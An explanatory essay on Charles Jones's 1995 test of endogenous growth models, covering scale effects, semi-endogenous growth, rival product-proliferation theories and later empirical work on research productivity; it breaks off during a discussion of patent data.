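# Charles Jones's 1995 Time-Series Test of Endogenous Growth Models

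## What growth models predicted before 1995

Growth economists try to explain why output per person keeps rising decade after decade. Around 1990, several of them built models in which increasing the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Charles I. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested that prediction against post-war data from rich countries and rejected it. Economists still disagree about what should replace those models, and they now use Jones's result when they model growth driven by artificial intelligence.

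Growth theory has to explain a large rise in productivity. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, cites historical estimates that an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century earlier, which is compound growth of about 2.3 percent a year. Romer points out that the raw materials had not changed over the century, but the instructions for combining them had. For example, people once used iron oxide only as a pigment; by the 1980s they were coating plastic tape with it to make videocassettes.

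### Solow's model and level effects

The standard account before the 1980s was the one that Robert Solow published in 1956. In a common form, its production function is

Y = K^(1−α)(A·L)^α

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines and buildings), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how strongly output responds to labour as against capital. Because capital's exponent, 1−α, is below 1, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, while wear and tear goes on taking the same share of the stock every year. A country that starts to save more will therefore build up capital for a time. In the end the whole of the extra saving goes into maintaining the larger stock, and the boost to growth is over.

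Only a rising A can keep output per worker growing indefinitely. Solow assumed that A grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Romer interprets Solow's A as a public input that every firm can use in full and nobody is paid for. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they usually work with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. In the equation above, TFP equals A^α, so its growth rate is α times that of A.

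Jones calculates how much a higher investment rate raises output per person in such an economy. If a country invests a quarter of its output and capital's exponent is also a quarter, permanently raising the investment rate by one percentage point eventually makes output per person 1.33 percent higher than it would have been. With an exponent of one third, the gain is 2 percent. This is a level effect, because growth changes only temporarily before returning to its old rate. A growth effect changes the growth rate permanently, and even a very small one eventually overtakes any level effect. An economy that grows at 2.1 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 10 percent richer after a century, and the gap keeps widening.

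In Solow's model, then, a government that encourages saving or investment can produce only level effects. A Reed College coursebook calls this conclusion "not obviously counterfactual", but many economists found it counterintuitive. The model also left the main cause of growth unexplained. Endogenous growth theory is the work that economists began in the 1980s to fix this. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, describes the theory's common idea, which is that growth is an outcome of the economic system itself, not of "forces that impinge from outside".

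The first wave of models, the AK models, avoids diminishing returns by broadening the definition of capital. If capital includes people's skills as well as machines, doubling both might double output. Output is then a constant multiple of capital, Y = A·K, where A is a fixed number rather than a growing stock of technology. The growth rate is A·i − d, where i is the share of output that the economy invests and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose A is 0.3 and d is 4 percent. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows at 2 percent a year indefinitely, and one that invests 25 percent grows at 3.5 percent. A tax break for investment therefore has a growth effect. However, the AK models explain little about where inventions come from, and Romer criticized the closely related "learning by doing" models for the same weakness. In those models, knowledge is a by-product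 of ordinary production or schooling, so they can't account for firms that deliberately pay for research.

### Why ideas bring increasing returns

The second wave, the research-based models, centres on such firms. Romer published one of these models in 1990. Grossman and Helpman presented another in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989), which appeared in a journal in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* in 1992.

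These models all rest on the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. Romer explains this by contrasting a design with the ability to add. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Once a design exists, any number of factories can use it at the same time, and copying it costs almost nothing.

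Romer illustrates how this affects production with the example of a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 200,000 of the better drives a year. Twice the inputs would then yield three times the original storage, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

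Increasing returns also rule out the textbook market in which every firm takes prices as given. If competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, sales cover production but leave nothing for the engineers who designed it. A firm will pay for research only if it can charge more than that cost, and in these models a patent allows it to do so. The patent covers only the product, so rival inventors can still learn from the design, and some of the benefit of each invention goes to later researchers.

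The three models represent invention differently. In Romer's, A is the number of designs, and each new design adds another kind of capital good to those already in use. Grossman and Helpman keep the number of products fixed and put each product on a "quality ladder". Entrepreneurs race to bring out the next version, and the winner holds the market until somebody overtakes it. In Aghion and Howitt's model, innovators also displace incumbents, but each innovation improves every product in the economy. These differences affect whether the market does too much or too little research, but they matter much less for what drives growth. Grossman and Helpman show that simple versions of the variety and quality models reduce to the same set of equations.

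### The growth rate in the research-based models

That likeness allows Jones to represent the whole family with two equations:

Y = K^(1−α)(A·L_Y)^α

Ȧ/A = δL_A

Y, K and α mean the same as in Solow's model. A is now the stock of knowledge, which grows through research. The workforce L consists of L_Y workers who produce goods and L_A researchers, so L_Y + L_A = L. Ȧ is the increase in knowledge per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is the growth rate of knowledge, and δ is the amount each researcher adds to that rate.

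The production function reflects the nonrivalry of ideas. Doubling K and L_Y alone doubles output, since the new factories can use the existing ideas. Doubling A too more than doubles output. If α is two thirds, output rises by a factor of about 3.2.

The research equation contains a stronger assumption, which is easier to see in the form Ȧ = δL_A·A. Each researcher produces δA of new knowledge a year, an amount strictly proportional to existing knowledge. Romer motivates this by comparing two engineers with equal education, one working today and one a hundred years ago. Today's engineer is more productive because she can draw on a century of solved design problems. The example makes it plausible that knowledge helps research, but it does not establish that doubling knowledge exactly doubles a researcher's productivity (that φ, the exponent on A in Jones's later notation, equals 1). Romer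 acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If the benefit of past knowledge tapered off, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer kept strict proportionality because it made the algebra tractable and because recent history offered no evidence that research opportunities were running out.

From the two equations the long-run growth rate follows in a few steps. Let s be the share of the workforce in research, so that L_A = sL. Knowledge then grows at the rate δsL. If s and L stay constant, so does this rate, and the economy can settle on a balanced growth path, a state in which the growth rates of all the model's variables are constant. On such a path capital and output must grow at the same rate, because the growth rate of capital depends on the ratio of output to capital and would drift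 if that ratio drifted. Call the common rate g. The production function makes the growth of output equal to (1−α) times the growth of capital plus α times the growth of A, with nothing from L_Y, which is constant. So g = (1−α)g + α·δsL, and therefore

g = δsL

With a constant population this is also the growth rate of output per person.

In the formula, growth depends on the number of researchers, sL, and not just on their share of the workforce, s. Suppose an economy has 100 million workers, 1 percent of whom do research, and each million researchers adds 2 percentage points to growth. Income per person then rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. If the workforce doubles to 200 million and the research share stays at 1 percent, there are 2 million researchers, growth is 4 percent a year, and income doubles in less than 18 years. Economists call this effect of an economy's size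 on its growth rate a scale effect. Jones notes that the effect is stronger in the full models, because a larger market makes research more profitable and so raises s as well.

If the population keeps growing, the growth rate keeps rising. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and s is fixed, the number of researchers also grows by 1 percent a year, and so does the growth rate of knowledge. That rate would double about every 70 years, rising from 2 percent to 16 percent after 210 years, when knowledge would double in under five years. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, makes this point with a simple version of the model without capital, in which the growth rate of income per person itself grows exponentially.

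Romer, Grossman and Helpman defined scale more carefully than the formula suggests. In Romer's model, the L in the research equation is human capital, meaning education and training. Adding unskilled workers does not change the growth rate, so Romer argued that a huge population does not by itself give China or India fast growth. Grossman and Helpman write of their basic model that "a larger resource base implies faster growth", then add a second kind of labour to see how far the claim holds. More skilled labour, which research uses heavily, speeds up growth, while more unskilled labour may slow it by drawing skilled people into other work. These refinements change which input has to grow before growth accelerates, but the models still predict acceleration if the supply of skilled people is growing too.

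### Policy, trade and the constant population

The scale effect did not look like a defect at the time, and the models that had it implied that policy could permanently change the growth rate, which it could not do in Solow's model. A research subsidy raises s, and since g = δsL, a rise in s from 1 percent of the workforce to 1.25 percent would permanently lift growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. Romer also had reason to think that a market left to itself does too little research, because inventors receive nothing for the help their work gives later researchers, and a patent holder captures only part of what a new design is worth to its users. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the market can also do too much research. An innovator takes over the profits of the firm it displaces, a private gain with no matching gain to society. When the steps on the quality ladder are very small or very large,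 this leads to too much research, and the right policy is a tax. In both models, a tax or subsidy on research changes the growth rate permanently. Subsidies for machinery, which affected long-run growth in the AK models, have no effect on it in Romer's, because they make skilled people more valuable in manufacturing and research alike.

The models predicted larger gains from trade, because two identical countries that merge their economies double the L in the formula without any population growth. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, concluded that integration between two similar developed economies, through trade in goods or flows of ideas, "can cause a permanent increase in the worldwide rate of growth". This requires researchers in the two countries to work on different problems, since inventing the same thing twice adds nothing. Romer found some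 support in work by the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff on the early nineteenth-century United States, where patenting rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a navigable river. This is good evidence that inventors respond to market size, but it does not show that a larger market makes a whole economy grow permanently faster.

All of these results assume a constant population. Romer fixed both the labour force and the stock of human capital, "largely for technical reasons", because the mathematics is far simpler when growth rates are constant, and the research equation doesn't allow constant growth rates if L is growing. Romer added that human capital must eventually approach a ceiling anyway, since each person has a limited number of years in which to learn. Grossman and Helpman also took the supply of labour as given. With L constant, δsL is a fixed number, and the dependence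 on size comes up only when one compares two economies or joins them together. Jones observes that comparisons between countries are a poor test of this dependence, because a small country can grow on ideas from a large one.

The history of a single economy is harder to explain away. Romer had already written that both the total stock of human capital and the fraction of it in research were surely higher than ever before. He counted this in the model's favour, because incomes had also grown at unprecedented rates in the twentieth century. But the same equation also implies that growth should rise with research from one decade to the next, and the number of researchers in the rich countries rose very quickly after 1950.

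## The 1995 test and the model Jones drew from it

Grossman and Helpman's survey of growth research mentioned at least ten things that might permanently change a country's growth rate, including investment, schooling, exports and population growth. Jones noticed that many of them had risen substantially in rich countries since the Second World War. Americans aged 25 and over had 9.3 years of education on average in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Many OECD economies had also opened up to trade. If these changes had permanently raised growth rates, growth should have sped up, but it had not.

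### The logic of the test

Jones turned this observation into a general test. Suppose a model implies that a variable X permanently affects growth, but growth shows no lasting change over a long period. If the model is right, either X shows no lasting change, or some other variable has moved in the opposite direction by just enough to cancel its effect. The test only compares trends, so it doesn't require an estimate of how strongly X affects growth.

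Jones first showed that the US growth rate had been flat. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to US income per person since 1880 and uses it to forecast income in 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. Starting the later period in 1950, which leaves out the Depression and the war, raises its average to 1.91 percent.

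Formal statistical tests also suggest that average growth was constant. When growth is unusually high or low in one year, only about a quarter of the deviation carries over into the next, and a search for a date when average growth shifted found no significant break. However, annual growth fluctuates so much that its long-run average is hard to estimate precisely. Average growth rose by just under 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88 points. The data are therefore consistent even with a doubling of the underlying growth rate.

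The record of fourteen other rich countries is less consistent. In six of them (Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), growth was significantly faster after 1950 than before 1930. The war had badly damaged all of these except Australia, and Jones suggests that they grew quickly because new machines and buildings add most to output where many of the old ones are gone. If so, growth should slow as a country finishes rebuilding, as Japan's did. From 1950 to 1988, none of the fourteen countries had a significant upward trend in growth, and five had a significant downward one. Jones ran the rest of his tests on the years after 1950.

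### Investment and the AK models

In the AK models, a country that permanently invests a larger share of its output grows permanently faster. Equipment spending in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States rose from just over 4 percent of GDP in the early 1950s to more than 7 percent in the late 1980s, and in Japan it rose from about 3.5 percent to more than 9 percent. Yet growth in these countries stayed flat or fell. Jones found no plausible offsetting force, since education and openness to trade had also increased. Oil shocks could not explain the result either, because energy prices rose more slowly than consumer prices over the whole period.

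He then estimated how long a rise in investment affects growth, using annual data for the fifteen countries. When the investment share rises permanently by one percentage point, most of the extra growth comes in the same year, and the effect is almost gone after six years. Good years also encourage firms to invest, which could distort this estimate, but when Jones allowed for that, the effect still lasted less than eight years. He concluded overall that it lasts eight to ten years at most. Output per person ends up 1.1 to 1.2 percent higher, a little below the 1.33 percent that Solow's model implies.

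These estimates measure how quickly the effect fades, but not whether it fades, because Jones built that assumption into the regression. He also ran a version without the assumption and found no sign of a permanent effect, but he did not publish the results. The case against the AK models therefore rests mainly on the opposite trends in investment and growth.

### The number of researchers

The research-based models make a more extreme prediction, because their research equation, Ȧ/A = δL_A, makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. Jones tested this equation directly, using TFP growth as a proxy for the growth of knowledge. This avoids a problem with income data. Income can grow unusually fast or slowly for years while a country adjusts its stock of capital, but the research equation should hold even then.

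The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, which Jones describes as a more than fivefold increase. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987. The numbers for France and Germany also rose strongly, and real spending on R&D followed a similar path. Over the same decades, total factor productivity growth fell in France and Japan and showed no clear trend in Germany or the United States.

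If five times as many researchers produce five times as much growth, an economy that grew at 2 percent a year in 1950 should have been growing at 10 percent by the late 1980s. Income per person would have doubled every seven years instead of every 35. Jones called the prediction "wildly at odds with empirical evidence".

### How well the test holds up

The gap is too large for imprecise growth estimates to explain. Suppose that US growth was 1.81 percent in 1950, the average before 1929, then rose in proportion to a research workforce that grew steadily to five times its size. Growth between 1950 and 1987 would have averaged about 4.5 percent, 2.7 points above the earlier average. The confidence interval allows an increase of at most 1.88 points. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) acknowledged that growth had risen slightly, from 1.75 percent in 1870–1929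 to 1.95 percent in 1950–1994. This increase is far smaller than the research-based models predict.

A second problem is that ideas cross borders, so testing the equation one country at a time can give misleading results. Jones therefore treated France, Germany, Japan and the United States as a single economy. Research rose in all four, so any weighted total rose too, but TFP growth rose in none of them. Adding more countries could reconcile the models with the data only if research elsewhere had fallen enough to offset this increase, which Jones found hard to imagine.

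Something else may also have been pulling growth down. For the AK models to fit the data, that force would only have to cancel the effect of a modest rise in investment. For the research-based models to fit, it would have to grow exponentially, as the number of researchers did, and cut each researcher's contribution to growth by four fifths by the end of the period. Jones thought it "intellectually unpleasant" to assume a steady fall in productivity just to make the models fit. Still, the test rejects only the combination of a constant δ and strict proportionality. Research could still drive growth while each researcher's contribution shrinks for some systematic reason.

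The statistical evidence on research is weaker than the charts. In a footnote, Jones says he regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, with and without time lags, and found a negative or zero long-run effect. He gives no table, so readers can't check the size of the estimates or their margins of error. Even with a table, the regressions would add little to the charts, which already show that TFP growth has no upward trend while the number of researchers rises fivefold, so the two can't have a strong positive long-run relationship.

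Jones's data also leave out much inventive work. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) lists penicillin and the transistor among the ideas behind modern growth, along with just-in-time inventory methods and Wal-Mart's business model. The people who develop such business methods often don't count as R&D scientists or engineers. If their numbers grew more slowly than the official count, total research effort rose less than fivefold.

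Suppose that in 1950 there were four uncounted inventors for every official researcher, and that their number then only doubled while the number of official researchers rose from 200,000 to a million. The total would have risen from 1 million to 2.6 million, and the models would predict that growth rose from 2 percent to 5.2 percent instead of 10. To keep the prediction at 2 percent, the uncounted group would have had to disappear entirely, for instance because firms had moved all of these people into formal laboratories. Even if researchers had remained a constant share of the labour force, the models would still fail, because the labour force was growing exponentially in the OECD countries and the number of researchers would have grown with it.

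### Letting research get harder

Jones wanted to keep the part of Romer's model in which firms do research for profit. He changed only the equation for new knowledge, giving existing knowledge an exponent, φ:

Ȧ = δL_A·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders new discovery. Romer's model is the case φ = 1, and Jones assumed instead that φ is below 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers, but less than proportionally. If φ is 0, a researcher finds the same amount of new knowledge each year however much people already know. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next harder.

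Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

Ȧ/A = δL_A/A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. This can explain why growth stayed flat while the number of researchers rose, without assuming an unexplained fall in δ.

On a balanced growth path the growth rate of knowledge is constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The bottom grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. The top grows at the same rate as the number of researchers, which in the long run can't exceed the growth rate of the population, n, since researchers can never be more than the whole population. Setting the two rates equal gives (1−φ)g = n, and therefore

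g = n/(1−φ)

Output per person also grows at this rate, and the economy tends to return to it. If knowledge grows faster than g, the denominator grows faster than the number of researchers and growth slows, while if knowledge grows more slowly than g, growth speeds up.

The table shows what the formula implies when the population grows 1 percent a year. The last column gives the eventual gain in technology from permanently employing 25 percent more researchers than otherwise.

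| φ | Effect of doubling knowledge on each researcher's yearly discoveries | Long-run growth | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41 percent | 2 percent | 56 percent |
| 0 | no change | 1 percent | 25 percent |
| −1 | down 50 percent | 0.5 percent | 12 percent |

As φ approaches 1, the long-run growth rate rises without limit. When φ equals 1, the model becomes Romer's, and a growing population makes growth accelerate.

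In Jones's model of semi-endogenous growth, growth comes from research that firms choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Jones set out the full version in "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth", published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in August 1995. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he summarizes it as a modified Romer model that fits the data but lacks one of the main implications of endogenous growth theory, that policy can permanently change the growth rate.

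Edmund Phelps had already derived the link between population and growth in 1966, as had William Nordhaus in 1969, though Jones notes that Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". The link implies that exponential growth can't continue if the population stops growing. If φ is 0 and the number of researchers is constant, for example, knowledge increases by the same amount every year. Income keeps rising, but the same yearly addition is a shrinking percentage of the total.

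Educating researchers better raises the level of income but can't keep growth going, because people can't spend ever more years at school. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers the case in which each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. If every researcher receives 20 years of education, each is more productive than an unschooled worker by a fixed multiple. Better education could substitute for a growing number of researchers only if each generation's learning rose in full proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

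### Why a research subsidy no longer changes long-run growth

The share of the workforce in research, s, does not appear in g = n/(1−φ). A subsidy that permanently raises s therefore leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. It does make the economy richer. Rearranging the research equation for a balanced growth path, with L_A = sL, gives the level of knowledge:

A = (δsL/g)^(1/(1−φ))

In Romer's model, the same subsidy, which raises the research share from 1 to 1.25 percent of the workforce, permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. In Jones's model, with φ at 0.5 and the population growing by 1 percent a year, growth also jumps to 2.5 percent at first, because 25 percent more researchers are working with the same stock of knowledge. As knowledge rises above its old path, each further percentage increase takes more research, and growth drifts back towards 2 percent. Technology ends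 up 56 percent higher than it would have been without the subsidy. Output per person rises very slightly less, because fewer people are left to produce goods.

Growth can take a very long time to return to its old rate. In this example, it is still about 2.2 percent after 70 years. The two models therefore give fairly similar answers for the first few decades after a subsidy but disagree about the distant future. The phrase "only a level effect" could also mislead a government, because a 56 percent gain in technology is large.

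In the same equation, with φ at 0.5, doubling the population eventually makes technology four times as advanced but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Jones stresses that his model still has a scale effect on the level of income. He adds that if families' decisions about children depend on economic conditions, a government that influences those decisions can influence long-run growth. Other economists tried to restore a direct effect of research policy on growth with models in which a larger economy can spread its researchers over more products.

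### Duplicated research

The equation so far assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a given year. In practice some of them will work on the same problem and find the same answer. Jones allows for this with a second exponent, λ:

Ȧ = δL_A^λ·A^φ

Here λ is the percentage rise in the flow of new ideas when research input rises by 1 percent. It equals 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work and is lower if they do. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of discoveries by only 41 percent. On a balanced growth path the top of the fraction now grows at λn, so the formula becomes

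g = λn/(1−φ)

The fraction λ/(1−φ), called the returns ratio, is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research input doubles once. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, the ratio is 2, so technology doubles twice. The ratio is also 2 if λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.75. In both cases, long-run growth is 2 percent when the population grows by 1 percent, so we can't use data on long-run growth alone to separate the effect of duplicated research from the difficulty of finding new ideas.

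### Steady growth away from the balanced path

The steady US growth record is also hard to reconcile with the new model. Jones reports that the share of US workers doing R&D roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1 percent. In a semi-endogenous model, such a rise should temporarily speed up growth, but US growth shows no such acceleration and looks like that of an economy that was on its balanced growth path throughout.

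Jones's explanation is that growth can be steady without being sustainable. A single rise in the research share boosts growth temporarily, but repeated rises can hold it at a constant rate above n/(1−φ). The US research workforce grew by more than 4 percent a year between 1950 and the late 1980s, much faster than any rich country's population could grow for long. When Jones used his model to account for US growth between 1950 and 1993, he attributed less than 20 percent of it to population growth in the countries that produce new ideas, and the rest to rising education levels and research shares. Neither can rise forever, so the model predicts that growth will eventually slow unless something else takes their place.

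## The rival explanation and the evidence since 1998

Growth economists largely accepted that growth per researcher had fallen since 1950, but not all of them accepted Jones's explanation that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. In 1998 Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Aghion and Howitt offered another. In their models, a team of fixed size can keep improving one product at the same rate forever, but a larger economy has more products and must divide its researchers among more teams.

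### More products for more people

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote in the 1930s about the history of merchant shipping. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors often solve one problem in several different ways at about the same time. James Watt designed a linkage to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, but Gilfillan found 20 ways of doing the same job in a book from 1901. Young reasoned that a larger market makes it worthwhile to develop more of these alternatives. Consumers gain from the wider choice, but if each alternative needs its own engineers, total research can rise without any product improving faster.

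Let B be the number of products. If research on each product works as it does in Romer's model, quality improves at the rate

g = δsL/B

where sL is the number of researchers, so sL/B is the number per product. New firms keep entering the market until another product would no longer pay, and in these models that keeps B in proportion to the population. Suppose an economy has a million researchers working on a million products and quality improves by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles, two million researchers work on two million products, and quality still improves by 2 percent a year.

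Growth now depends on the share of the workforce in research, s, rather than the number of researchers. In most of these models, a research subsidy therefore raises growth permanently, as in Romer's. Growth also continues if the population stops growing, which mattered to Young, who objected that Jones had removed the scale effect "only by purging all long-run growth from the model". In Young's own model, however, a proportional subsidy to innovation doesn't raise growth permanently. It draws in new products until the extra profit is gone, so the research effort behind each product doesn't change, and neither does the growth rate.

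Jones replied in 1999, in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, that these results depend on the number of products growing in exact proportion to the population. If instead B = L^β, quality improves at the rate δsL^(1−β), which is constant in a growing population only if β equals 1. The table shows how doubling the population affects an economy with 2 percent quality growth if its research share stays the same.

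| β | Number of products | Researchers per product | New rate of quality growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41 percent | up 41 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 0.9 | up 87 percent | up 7 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 1 | up 100 percent | no change | 2 percent |
| 1.1 | up 114 percent | down 7 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 1.5 | up 183 percent | down 29 percent | 1.4 percent |

If β is below 1, teams grow with the population, and the scale effect that Jones rejected in 1995 returns. If β is above 1, teams shrink and quality growth eventually dies out, leaving only growth from the widening range of products, which depends on population growth, as in Jones's own model. The 1998 models also keep Romer's assumption that φ equals 1, so they require exact values for two parameters.

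This objection is weaker over a century than over the very long run. With β at 0.9, doubling the population raises growth only from 2 to 2.1 percent, and doubling takes 70 years at 1 percent population growth. Jones accepted that the models would describe growth well if both parameters were close to 1, and that only empirical work could settle whether they were. He also pointed out that three of the papers had "without scale effects" in their titles, although all of them keep a scale effect on the level of income because a larger population has more products.

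### Fewer new researchers, no slowdown

In the semi-endogenous model, steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. In Schumpeterian models with product proliferation, it only requires the economy to keep spending the same share of its resources on research. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared these requirements with data for 1950 to 2000. The research workforce of the five largest rich economies grew by an average of 4.7 percent a year, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds over the period. US TFP growth averaged 1.4 percent and had no significant trend. US spending on R&D stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000.

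Ha and Howitt then tested for cointegration. Two series that trend upwards are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. If the semi-endogenous model is right, the logarithms of TFP and research input should be cointegrated, but Ha and Howitt found no cointegration with any of three measures of research. If the Schumpeterian models are right, research should keep pace with the size of the economy, so the ratio between the two should keep returning to a stable level. All seven ratios they tried passed this test.

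They also fitted each theory to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used it to forecast productivity up to 2000, given the actual research figures for the forecast years. Across twelve such forecasts, the semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice as large as its rival's. It kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

Other results in the same paper are less favourable to Schumpeterian theory. Researchers became a significantly larger share of the US workforce, which should have raised growth if growth depends on that share. The ratio of R&D to GDP is also steady only if it includes defence and space research, which made up more than half of R&D in some years. When that research is excluded, the ratio rises throughout the period and the trends fit the semi-endogenous model better, although the forecasts and the tests on spending still favour the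 Schumpeterian one. Ha and Howitt had a good reason to include defence and space research, since military research helped to create the modern computer and aircraft industries. Neither theory tracked TFP over the full period much better than a straight line did. The sample also ends in 2000, before US productivity growth slowed again.

Jones's 2002 point that growth can hold steady away from the balanced growth path offers a partial reply, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose growth in the number of researchers fell in a straight line from 7 percent a year to 2 percent over 50 years, and the returns ratio is 0.3. If φ is 0 and TFP growth starts at 1.4 percent, it rises to 1.5 percent and then slips to 1.3 percent. Nobody could detect such a small change, because annual TFP growth fluctuates by several percentage points. If φ is −2, the economy adjusts faster, and growth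 peaks at 1.6 percent before falling to just under 1.2 percent. Ha and Howitt recognized that the whole half-century might have been a transition. They answered that if adjustment takes that long, the theory's long-run predictions matter little for policy and the available data can't test them.

Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, doubts many of the tests. He reviewed 17 studies that compare the two theories and found much support for the Schumpeterian theory, but at least one serious flaw in every study. Some count patents as if they measured knowledge. Others fill gaps in the research data by interpolation, or regress one trending series on another, which can produce a strong correlation between unrelated things. A test of whether a ratio returns to a stable level can also give a false positive if it takes too few past years into account. Ha and Howitt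 used this type of test on their seven ratios. They also had to use Jones's estimates of the number of researchers outside the United States for the years before 1965.

Herzer also shows that a constant research share doesn't favor either theory, because both allow it. On a semi-endogenous balanced growth path, the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, so their share is constant there too. His own tests use TFP, employment and actual counts of researchers from 1980 to 2014. He found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth in the United States and in a separate panel of 19 other OECD countries. Thirty-five years is a short period for testing a theory in which adjustment can take longer, and the 19 countries are not independent tests, since they share many of the same ideas. Still, his results contradict most earlier studies, so the answer clearly depends heavily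 on the choice of data and method.

### Research on a single product

Economy-wide data can't easily separate the theories, because both explain why total research rises without raising growth. Their predictions differ more sharply for individual products. If product proliferation is the whole explanation, a team of constant size should keep improving its product at a constant rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) by measuring research productivity separately for different products, industries and firms. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They measured growth in whatever way suited the case, such as by crop yields in agriculture or life expectancy in medicine, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

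Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell sharply in the other cases they studied. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that it halves every 13 years, so the number of researchers has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

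The 1998 models can't explain the chip result as they stand, because research effort on a single product line rose enormously but the rate of improvement did not. The economy-wide estimate is a longer and more careful version of Jones's 1995 comparison. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the theories, because a growing number of products would also lower growth per researcher across the economy.

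### Replacing exhausted products

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues accept that each line of research is eventually exhausted, but their model still produces constant long-run growth. In the model, established firms develop existing products until they run out of ideas, while new firms do the research that creates entirely new products. Film cameras, for example, progressed from simple boxes to reflex cameras. Once engineers had little left to improve, the digital camera gave them new things to work on, such as sensors and image-processing software.

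The model relies on two assumptions. First, the cost of entering a market rises with wages, which keeps the number of products proportional to the population. This is the same condition as β = 1, but here Aghion and colleagues can support it with evidence that the number of US firms has grown with the population and that R&D workers per firm have stayed roughly constant. Second, a new product's starting quality is proportional to the average quality of existing products. If every new product started at the same fixed quality, the gains from earlier development would disappear when old firms closed, and growth would again depend on population.

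The second assumption plays the same role as φ = 1 in Romer's model. Inventing a new product always takes the same amount of labour, however advanced existing products are, yet each generation of new products starts out better in proportion to what came before. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that newer US factories start out more productive than older ones did. This supports the idea that entrants learn from what exists, but the model requires them to inherit quality in full proportion. The chip data don't test this because they follow one line of products, not the jump to the next.

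Aghion and colleagues calibrate the model to US data with 2 percent growth, and present the results as illustrations of how it works, not as careful estimates. The growing number of products contributes only a third of a percentage point of that growth. If population growth fell from 1 percent to zero, income per person would still grow by 1.78 percent a year. A 10 percent subsidy for developing existing products raises long-run growth by about half a percentage point. A 10 percent subsidy for creating new products lowers it by roughly 0.4 points, because more entry means more competition and less profit from improving any one product. If a government can't tell the two activities apart and subsidizes both equally, long-run growth doesn't change.

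### Counting patents

Because growth has not kept up with research, Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas have become harder to find, but they do not observe ideas directly. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use patents to measure ideas, and examine the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They matched US patents to Census records on almost all private employers from 1977 onwards.

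In the first step, they found no general decline. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which much earlier work relied on, but it rose even there when patents were weighted by later citations or limited to breakthroughs. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents; by the 2010s, it could expect about 4.8 percent more.

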